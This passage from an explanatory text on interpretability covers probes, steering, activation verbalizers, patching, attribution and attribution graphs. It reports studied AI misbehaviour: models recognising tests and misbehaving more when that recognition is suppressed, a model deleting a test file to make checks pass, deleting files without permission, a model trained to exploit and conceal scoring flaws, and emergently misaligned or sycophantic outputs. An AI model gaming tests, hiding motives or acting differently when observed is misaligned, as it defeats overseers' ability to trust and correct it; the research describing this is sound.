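The average is (2, 2, 2) for the tests and (0, 2, 1) for the ordinary prompts. Subtracting gives d = (2, 0, 1), and the midpoint is m = (1, 2, 1.5). The score for Test A is 2 × (3 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 2) + 1 × (2 − 1.5) = 4.5. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

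The probe classifies all four prompts correctly, but it may have learned to detect something other than tests. Suppose the third number represents formal wording, and both tests happened to be formal. A formal request from an ordinary user, with activations (0, 2, 5), scores 1.5, so the probe wrongly classifies it as a test. A casually worded test, with activations (2, 2, −1), scores −0.5, so the probe wrongly classifies it as an ordinary request.

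More prompts like the first four would never reveal this mistake, so the last step uses new kinds of input. The engineer could fix the probe by adding formal ordinary prompts and casual tests until both groups were equally formal on average. The third number would then drop out of the score, as the second did.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can also succeed by memorising its examples. If h has 4,000 numbers and there are only 500 labelled prompts, some direction and threshold will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on new prompts exposes much of this memorisation, but a probe that has memorised particular words can still do well if the new prompts contain the same words.

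Control tasks measure how well a probe can do by memorizing labels. For a probe that distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher could randomly label every word in the vocabulary 1 or 2 and train an identical probe to predict those labels. The labels played no part in the model's training, so the second probe can do well only by learning which word has which label. If the first probe scores 95% and the second 55%, the activations probably represent the difference between nouns and verbs in an accessible form. If the second scores 93%, the first result is poor evidence about the model. Comparing trained networks with random ones, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders, guards against a similar mistake.

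As with latents, even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, a model's activations might record that a question contains a spelling mistake even though the mistake doesn't change the model's answer.

Researchers can test whether a direction matters by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream as the model runs:

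h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign. In the three-number example, adding half of d to Ordinary A changes its activations to (2, 1, 1.5) and its score to 2. Moving a vector along d must raise its score, so the higher score alone proves nothing. We get useful evidence by checking whether the model now writes what it would write in a test.

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its output, so researchers also steer with unrelated vectors of the same size. If only the probe's direction has the predicted effect, the model's later layers probably use information along that direction. But steering doesn't show that the direction was responsible for the output in the original run. Ablation tests this more directly by removing the information from that run.

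### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it. Such a model could behave well only during tests, and so look safer than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a probe for evaluation awareness much like the one above. Anthropic generated prompts that explicitly described a test, paired them with prompts that described the same situation without mentioning a test, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations.

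Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the results of a second method, an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. Anthropic therefore used the probe mainly as a cross-check, and published four examples that the verbalizer had flagged and that were also in the probe's top 5%. In one of them, Claude played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

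Anthropic also ran a steering experiment on an earlier version of the model. It built three directions from other pairs of prompts, one for recognising a test, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each from the residual stream, scaled to a tenth of the activations' typical size, which was about the most it could use without causing strange outputs. As controls, it used directions built from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

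Suppressing the evaluation directions made Claude less likely to mention that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Deception increased slightly, with no serious cases. The control directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

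The model's representations of being tested therefore affect at least some of its behaviour. This is only indirect evidence for the probe, because the probe's direction came from different prompts and Anthropic does not report steering with it.

### Concept vectors

Researchers can find a similar direction, called a concept vector, for almost any idea they can illustrate with contrasting examples. Anthropic made vectors for emotions by comparing activations on stories whose characters felt those emotions, and vectors for personality traits by prompting models to act in different ways.

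It used these to study destructive actions in an early version of Mythos Preview, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive action and had the model continue each one many times under steering. Vectors for positive emotions made the action more likely, while vectors for negative emotions and for a rigorous personality made it less likely. The positive vectors also tended to become more active shortly before such actions. A probe for positive emotion might therefore give an early warning, though an engineer probably wouldn't have thought to build one.

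Latents from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as ready-made probes. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which latents for concepts such as deception were unusually active. In one flagged transcript, a latent for guilt became active as Claude emptied files that it should have deleted. Claude did this because a bug in the training task had left it without a tool for deleting files.

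Averages can miss a concept that does not lie along a single straight direction. Recursive Feature Machines are an alternative for such cases. They first fit a classifier, f, that can be nonlinear, then compute which directions in the activations change its output most:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

Here n is the number of prompts, and ∇f(hᵢ) is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the activations on prompt i. M is a matrix that is largest along the directions that most affect the classifier's output. The method stretches the activations along those directions, fits a new classifier and repeats. The concept vector is the leading eigenvector of the final M, which is the direction in which M is largest.

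If f is the linear score from the earlier example, its gradient is (2, 0, 1) for every prompt, so the concept vector is the same as the probe's direction, apart from its length and sign. The two methods can give different directions when f is nonlinear. A more flexible classifier can more easily fit chance patterns in the data, so this method needs the same tests on new kinds of input and the same steering controls.

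### Putting activations into words

Probes and concept vectors find only the concepts that someone has decided to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation in ordinary text, without needing a list of concepts in advance. The verbalizer in the Mythos Preview system card uses this method.

It consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. As Anthropic explains in a summary of the work, researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes, so they check whether it contains enough information to recover the activation. Training minimises

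L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original vector, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both networks on another Claude model's summaries of text. The reconstructions then accounted for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%, but the descriptions still miss a good deal.

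Good reconstruction could also be misleading, because the two networks might develop a private code in which the choice of words carried information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

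### How researchers check the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared such claims with the original text and found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to test any single claim reliably.

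These checks apply to claims about the text, which anyone can look up, but claims about what the model believes or intends need a different kind of evidence.

Steering can help test whether a description of an activation is accurate. In an experiment with odd and even numbers, researchers took the description of an activation at the end of a line about rewards and changed it to present even numbers as "penalised" instead of "rewarded". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, which turns descriptions into vectors, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. Since the edit changed only how the description presented even numbers, the description seems to have captured something that influenced the answer. A similar edit to a description of a half-finished poem changed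 Claude's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but this worked only about half the time.

Another check is to look for independent evidence of what a description suggests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote a word of it. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions helped them find a cause in the model's training, and they could confirm the faulty data without trusting the descriptions.

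Evaluation awareness is harder to check because nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness made the descriptions mention tests more often, and steering it away made them mention tests less often. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests generally reduced these mentions, although some differences were too small to be conclusive.

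The researchers then examined 16 standard evaluations, taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. On one evaluation, the method found less awareness than reading the model's written reasoning did, because the sample mostly missed the short passage in which the model mentioned a test.

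For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined the verbalizer's descriptions with the model's written output. In simulated conversations designed to test its behaviour, the model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, it showed such awareness in roughly 0.3%. The difference between the two settings is better evidence for the method than either figure alone. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a later model, also shows significant awareness of being evaluated, which it does not always state.

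The verbalizer can also suggest motives that are missing from the written reasoning. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file was different from modifying one. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's output referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. The task's instructions had mentioned a reward, so grading unsurprisingly appeared in the activations. Anthropic did not test whether it influenced the decision to delete the file.

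An auditing experiment better shows how useful the descriptions are in practice. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. AI agents using the verbalizer could identify the underlying motive without seeing the model's training data. Agents using a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably, because its latents represented individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not their shared motive. The result depended on which layer the verbalizer read, since verbalizers trained on a later layer described the habits but not the motive.

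For the arithmetic problem, the descriptions suggest that Claude had worked out 491 before the tool returned 492. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the conflict without having planned to mislead anyone. Descriptions of individual activations could not show why Claude answered 491, so the team estimated how strongly different latents had influenced the answer. They found that the model had drawn on both numbers, but more heavily on 491.

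## Testing which internal parts cause an output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how strongly each latent had influenced Claude's answer of 491. A probe cannot establish this kind of causal influence. A part of a network, such as a neuron, a latent or a whole layer, causes an output if changing that part alone would change the output. To test this, an engineer runs the model on the same input with the same weights, overwrites one activation partway through and lets the later layers recompute. Zeller did much the same when he halted his program and set the list length to 2.

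The engineer also needs a score, M, to read from the output, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. If a is the part's normal activation and a′ is the replacement, then:

effect = M(a′) − M(a)

The result depends on the choice of a′.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), because zero has no special meaning. If a neuron's activation is usually about 5, setting it to 0 is a large change.

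Either kind of ablation removes everything the activation represents. For example, a model given "The Colosseum is in" should answer "Rome". Its activations represent the landmark, but also that the text is in English and concerns a location. Ablating a part could make the answer wrong by damaging any of this information.

Activation patching is more precise because it uses two prompts that differ in a single fact. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two landmarks:

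1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.
4. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 on the patched run. The patch has raised the score by 6 of the 9 points that separate the two prompts, so the patched activation carries much of the information about which landmark the prompt names. The test can't find the parts that deal with English, because both prompts are in English. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt to find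 those parts.

The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "Paris", while copying a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for "Paris".

Restoring parts of a network and spoiling them can identify different parts as causes. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Attention copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that activates only when both words are present then promotes "Prize". If an engineer starts from random words and restores one part at a time, only restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", because neither word is enough without the other. If the engineer starts from the correct prompt and spoils one part at a time, spoiling the attention,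 the neuron or either word breaks the answer. In a network where either of two parts was enough, spoiling one would not change the answer, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### When other parts compensate

Real networks contain such backups. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, can complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". A few heads do most of the copying of the name, but when researchers ablate them, other heads take over some of it.

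*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers. Heimersheim and Nanda put it at about 70% of the lost effect, so if a part added 10 to the right answer's logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several families of models. It varied a lot between prompts and was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

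Ablating several parts together can reveal backups, which take over when other parts are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to find eight known backup heads among GPT-2 small's 144 heads. It scored each method by the chance that it ranked a backup head above a non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

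Researchers call this compensation self-repair, which suggests that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion weights that judged statements true or false, where one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting those neurons' signal, they varied its strength, λ. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. The contribution of a later part to the right verdict, E, roughly followed a straight line:

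E(λ) = b + γλ

where b is the part's contribution when λ is 0. Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is −2. In a normal run, the part lowers the right verdict's score by 1.5, and when the signal is gone it raises the score by 0.5. It looks like a backup coming into action, but the part has followed the same rule throughout.

Sixty-eight of the 81 later parts tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. The evidence comes mostly from one kind of task, though seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit also fitted the pattern. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a single ablation gives only one point on the line, so an engineer would learn more by testing several strengths.

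### Activations that never occur naturally

Overwriting an activation can put a network into a state that no input text would produce. Suppose an early neuron's activation never exceeds 8 in normal use, and a later neuron responds only when the early neuron's activation exceeds 10. Setting the early neuron to 12 activates the later one, which may change the output even though this connection plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

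*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. In its synthetic examples, this activates a hidden pathway, and the model then behaves as the researcher's hypothesis predicted, but through a different mechanism from the one proposed. Patching reduces this risk by using values from real runs, but combining Eiffel Tower activations in one layer with Colosseum activations everywhere else may still produce a state that never occurs naturally.

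Often this does no harm, because the difference doesn't affect what the later layers compute. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the harmless cases are hard to tell from the misleading ones because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. An engineer should probably trust a result more if it holds for several replacement values and pairs of prompts.

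### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Measuring effects exactly by ablation requires a separate run for each part, which is impractical for a dictionary of two million latents. Gradient attribution instead estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients.

Let L be the model's loss on a particular completion, a a part's activation and ā its average. The exact effect of replacing a with ā is:

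ΔL = L(ā) − L(a)

Let g be the gradient ∂L/∂a, the slope of the loss at the normal activation. If the loss were a straight line with that slope, then:

L(ā) ≈ L(a) + g(ā − a)

Subtracting L(a) from both sides gives the estimate:

ΔL ≈ −g(a − ā)

Suppose the gradient is −0.4, the activation is 3 and the average is 1. The estimate is −(−0.4) × (3 − 1) = 0.8, so ablating the part should raise the loss by about 0.8. Since the loss is −log p, the completion would become a little less than half as likely, which suggests that the part helped produce it. If a part is already at its average activation, its estimate is zero whatever the gradient, because replacing the activation with the average would change nothing.

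For a latent with direction d, the same reasoning applies to the activation vector h and its average h̄:

ΔL ≈ −(g · d)((h − h̄) · d)

where g is now the gradient with respect to the whole vector.

The estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between a and ā. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the activation is the difference between their logits. Softmax then gives the chosen token a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). If a is 6, the probability is 0.9975 and the loss is 0.0025. The loss is saturated at this point, meaning that it is almost flat, with a slope of about −0.0025. If ā is 0, the estimated increase in loss is 0.0025 × 6 = 0.015. Setting the activation to 0 actually lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.69, nearly 50 times the estimate.

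Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope at several points between a and ā. At activations of 5, 3 and 1, the slopes are about −0.007, −0.047 and −0.269. Their average is −0.108, which gives an estimate of 0.65. This is close to the true value, but it requires computing three gradients instead of one.

Attention also contains a softmax, so it has the same problem. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates missed many important queries and keys. To fix this, it calculates the change in the attention shares exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

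Attribution can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with exact patching of the connections between parts. The estimates correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

More recent measurements show that the size of the error depends on the model and task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution.

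They found that most of the error came from curvature in the rest of the network, not in the part under test. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a single activation that changes by δ = ā − a:

ΔL ≈ gδ + ½Hδ²

where H is the second derivative of the loss. In the saturated example this raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.06, so for large changes Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the error on a name-copying task in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 20% to 3.5%. On factual recall it fell only from 53% to 49%.

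Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many estimates on a single prompt err in the same direction. They measured a small sample of effects and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test the largest estimates exactly.

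### Emergent misalignment

OpenAI used attribution to debug emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning to unrelated topics. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model's first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

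Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on one middle layer, and worked in two steps:

1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tended to bring out the bad behaviour, and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
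2. They steered GPT-4o with each of those latents, and had a language model grade the answers. This left ten latents that strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest latent, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm.

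Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning can easily make bad advice more likely by strengthening one of them, but this also brings out the character's many other bad habits. The latent might also be useful as a warning. It was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

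This was a fairly easy case, as the team acknowledges. The fault was already known and simple to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

### OpenAI's latent attribution study

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, aimed to improve on the two-step comparison. Steering every latent takes too much computation, so the earlier method tested only those whose activation had changed most. But a latent's activation can change a lot without causing the fault, and the first step might exclude the real cause. The comparison also needs two closely related models, one with the fault and one without.

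Their replacement finds candidates using only the faulty model. In the first case, they fine-tuned a model on inaccurate health information, which made it broadly misaligned. They chose prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. For every latent, they used the gradient formula to estimate its effect on each answer, averaged over the prompt's tokens. They then subtracted the estimate for the aligned answer from the estimate for the misaligned one, which helps cancel whatever the two answers share, such as their topic. Finally, they averaged these differences over the pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages.

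To check these latents, the researchers steered with each one, suppressing it in the misaligned model and, separately, activating it in a model without the fault. GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the 100 latents changed the behaviour in the expected direction. For comparison, the researchers also tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. Fewer of those did so, and their average effect was smaller.

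The second case was undesirable validation, in which a model endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The experiment used 148 pairs of completions, and attribution again found more latents that could control the behaviour than comparing activations did.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. It also had the strongest steering effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it was most active on heated political writing. Steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" latent.

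The two faults may therefore have a common cause. But a latent that makes almost any answer more extreme might raise both scores even if the faults normally have different causes.

### What steering shows

Steering can show that a latent is able to produce a behaviour, but not that it normally does. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent could make Claude describe itself as the bridge, but this doesn't show that the latent causes Claude's ordinary mistakes about its identity. Steering may also use activations far stronger than any that occur naturally. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made the answers incoherent.

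Suppressing a latent in the faulty model gives better evidence about the original fault. But subtracting a fixed vector at every token also changes tokens where the latent was inactive, so the model may improve for some other reason.

A latent can correct a behaviour without being its cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation had fallen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Boosting one of them, associated with the model's usual helpful manner, brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. But many of the latents that best corrected misalignment caused little of it when the researchers suppressed them in the original model.

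Attribution is useful here because it accounts for whether the latent was active when the model produced the bad answer, but it is only an estimate. A more direct test of the provocative latent would be to set it to its average value on the original prompts and measure how much less likely the misaligned completions became.

### Repairing the fault

Wang and colleagues also repaired emergent misalignment without using the latents. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and they then trained the resulting model on secure code. OpenAI reports that 120 examples were enough to lower the misalignment score to 0%, while a table in the paper gives 200. Training the model on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% after 35 steps.

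On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the advice may have suppressed the wider misbehaviour without undoing the training that caused it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason for caution in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string. In a related experiment, GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but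 to 25% when the instructions included such a coding format.

Other researchers have tried repairing only the parts that seem responsible for errors. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems that the models usually got wrong. They searched the MLPs for rows of weights (each row computes one number) whose removal would correct the wrong answers without spoiling the right ones. They began the search using corrected answers written by another language model, then refined it with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts with rows removed. They then narrowed the selection by restoring any rows that they didn't need to remove, and fine-tuned only the rows still selected.

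Removing the selected 1.40% of rows in Llama raised accuracy on the set of failures from 6% to 69%, and fine-tuning them instead raised it to 75.5%. Accuracy on the full mathematics benchmark improved from 73% to 77%. In Qwen, fine-tuning 1.49% of the rows raised it from 80% to 91%.

The choice of rows mattered. On four narrower groups of errors, starting the search from random sets of the same size led to an average accuracy of at most 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the selected rows. The results were weaker on reworded questions, where removing the rows found for the original wording raised accuracy by an average of 46 percentage points in Llama and only 15 in Qwen. At least in Qwen, the selected rows seem to be partly specific to the wording.

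Researchers also can't easily tell whether the selected rows caused the original errors, because removing the rows might produce the right answer in a way the model would not normally use. A diagnosis is easier to check if the researchers planted the fault themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights partly repaired a damaged copy of itself that had been unable to solve any of the test problems. It identified one damaged matrix in layer 30, then changed that matrix and 19 others. When the researchers kept the other 19 changes but left the layer 30 matrix damaged, the copy solved only one of 200 problems, so the repair depended on correctly diagnosing layer 30.

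Liu and colleagues also repaired medical errors, but accuracy on the selected failures overstated the improvement because these sets included the examples used for fine-tuning. That accuracy rose from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 81% in Llama. On the wider medical benchmark, Qwen improved by only one percentage point and Llama did not improve.

The repairs also lowered Llama's average score on eight other benchmarks, from 62.4% to 61.2% after the mathematics repair and to 59.75% after the medical one. Qwen's average barely changed. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that was not restricted to the selected rows, lowered Llama's average more, to 56.6% for mathematics and 58.9% for medicine.

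## Following a computation step by step with attribution graphs

Patching and ablation can show that a part of a network matters to an output, but not the steps that lead from the input to that part, or from that part to the output. A complete record of the arithmetic would contain every step but, according to the third premise of the strong claim, would be far too long for anyone to follow.

An attribution graph describes the same computation in far fewer steps. It is a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each influenced the others and the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a version that several other groups have since rebuilt. They used it on a small research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

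### Replacing the MLPs with a transcoder

The method starts with the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turned one into the other. A transcoder is a second network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the same input, using only a few units at a time from a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues call these units features, although a unit may not match anything the model represents.

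An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP's output at layer l adds up contributions from the features of every layer k up to l:

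ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ

Training sets the matrices E and D by minimising

L = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where yₗ is the real MLP output, dᵢ is a list of all the output weights of feature i, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs, because models often strengthen the same feature in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

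The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active at each token in the research model and 235 in Haiku.

To test the imitation, the researchers replaced every MLP in the research model with the output of its largest transcoder. They used prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. The altered model ranked the same token first as the original on 50% of these prompts. Mismatches this frequent, which arise partly because small errors build up from layer to layer, make the altered model a poor guide to the original.

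### Making the copy exact for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate copy for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record how each token divides its attention among earlier tokens and by what factors the layers rescale their inputs. They hold both fixed in the copy. Then they add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the original model's MLP output and the transcoder's approximation of it.

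The error terms force the copy to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Similarly, a program that always printed 11 and 14 would pass Zeller's test of sorting those two numbers, even though it can't sort.

Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes the influences easy to calculate. Between one feature and the next, the copy only multiplies by constants and adds. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is therefore:

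A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is an effective weight that adds up every direct route from s to t, along the residual stream and through attention. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input:

hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

Suppose a feature is active only when its total input exceeds 2. One source has an activation of 3 and an effective weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A second source contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.4. The total is 2.3, so the feature is active. Without the first source, the total would be 0.8, so the feature would be inactive.

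Each feature's input in an attribution graph is an exact sum of contributions, so the graph avoids the gradient estimates used in other attribution methods, which can be badly wrong when the slope changes. But the sum is exact only for the copy of the model used to build the graph, and the original model might compute the same answer differently.

### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, a program takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scales the edges coming into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting table P. Multiplying P by itself gives the strength of all the two-step paths, and the total influence along paths of any length is:

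B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if a word supplies 0.5 of a feature's input and that feature supplies 0.4 of the output's, the path through the feature has a strength of 0.2. If the word also has a direct edge to the output of 0.1, its total influence is 0.3.

The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then removes the weakest edges in a similar way. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. On one prompt, the standard setting left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236.

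Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers label the features by reading text that activates them, then group those that play the same role on the prompt. This grouping is manual and involves some judgement.

### How a model completes an acronym

The researchers gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", which is a single token for this model. The graph gives the following account:

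1. Three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but all that matters here is that it starts with D. "Analytics" and "Group" have features that play the same part for A and G.
2. Attention carries this information to the last token. There it activates features that promote outputs with each letter in the right position.
3. The features for D and A activate others that promote outputs starting with "DA".
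4. These activate features for "DAG", which raise the logit of that token.

Other features represent being inside an acronym that already has its N, which helps explain why the model doesn't write the N again. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

The researchers tested this account on the original model by reversing the sign of each feature group's activations. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, and reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features. Reversing the only feature for "A" as the second letter had little effect until they made the change five times as strong.

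Some of this agreement is automatic. The experiments hold attention fixed, as the graph does, so changing one feature is almost certain to change the features it feeds directly. The informative results are the changes further along the chain, especially in the output. The team also applied each change over whichever range of layers had the largest effect on the output, which makes success more likely.

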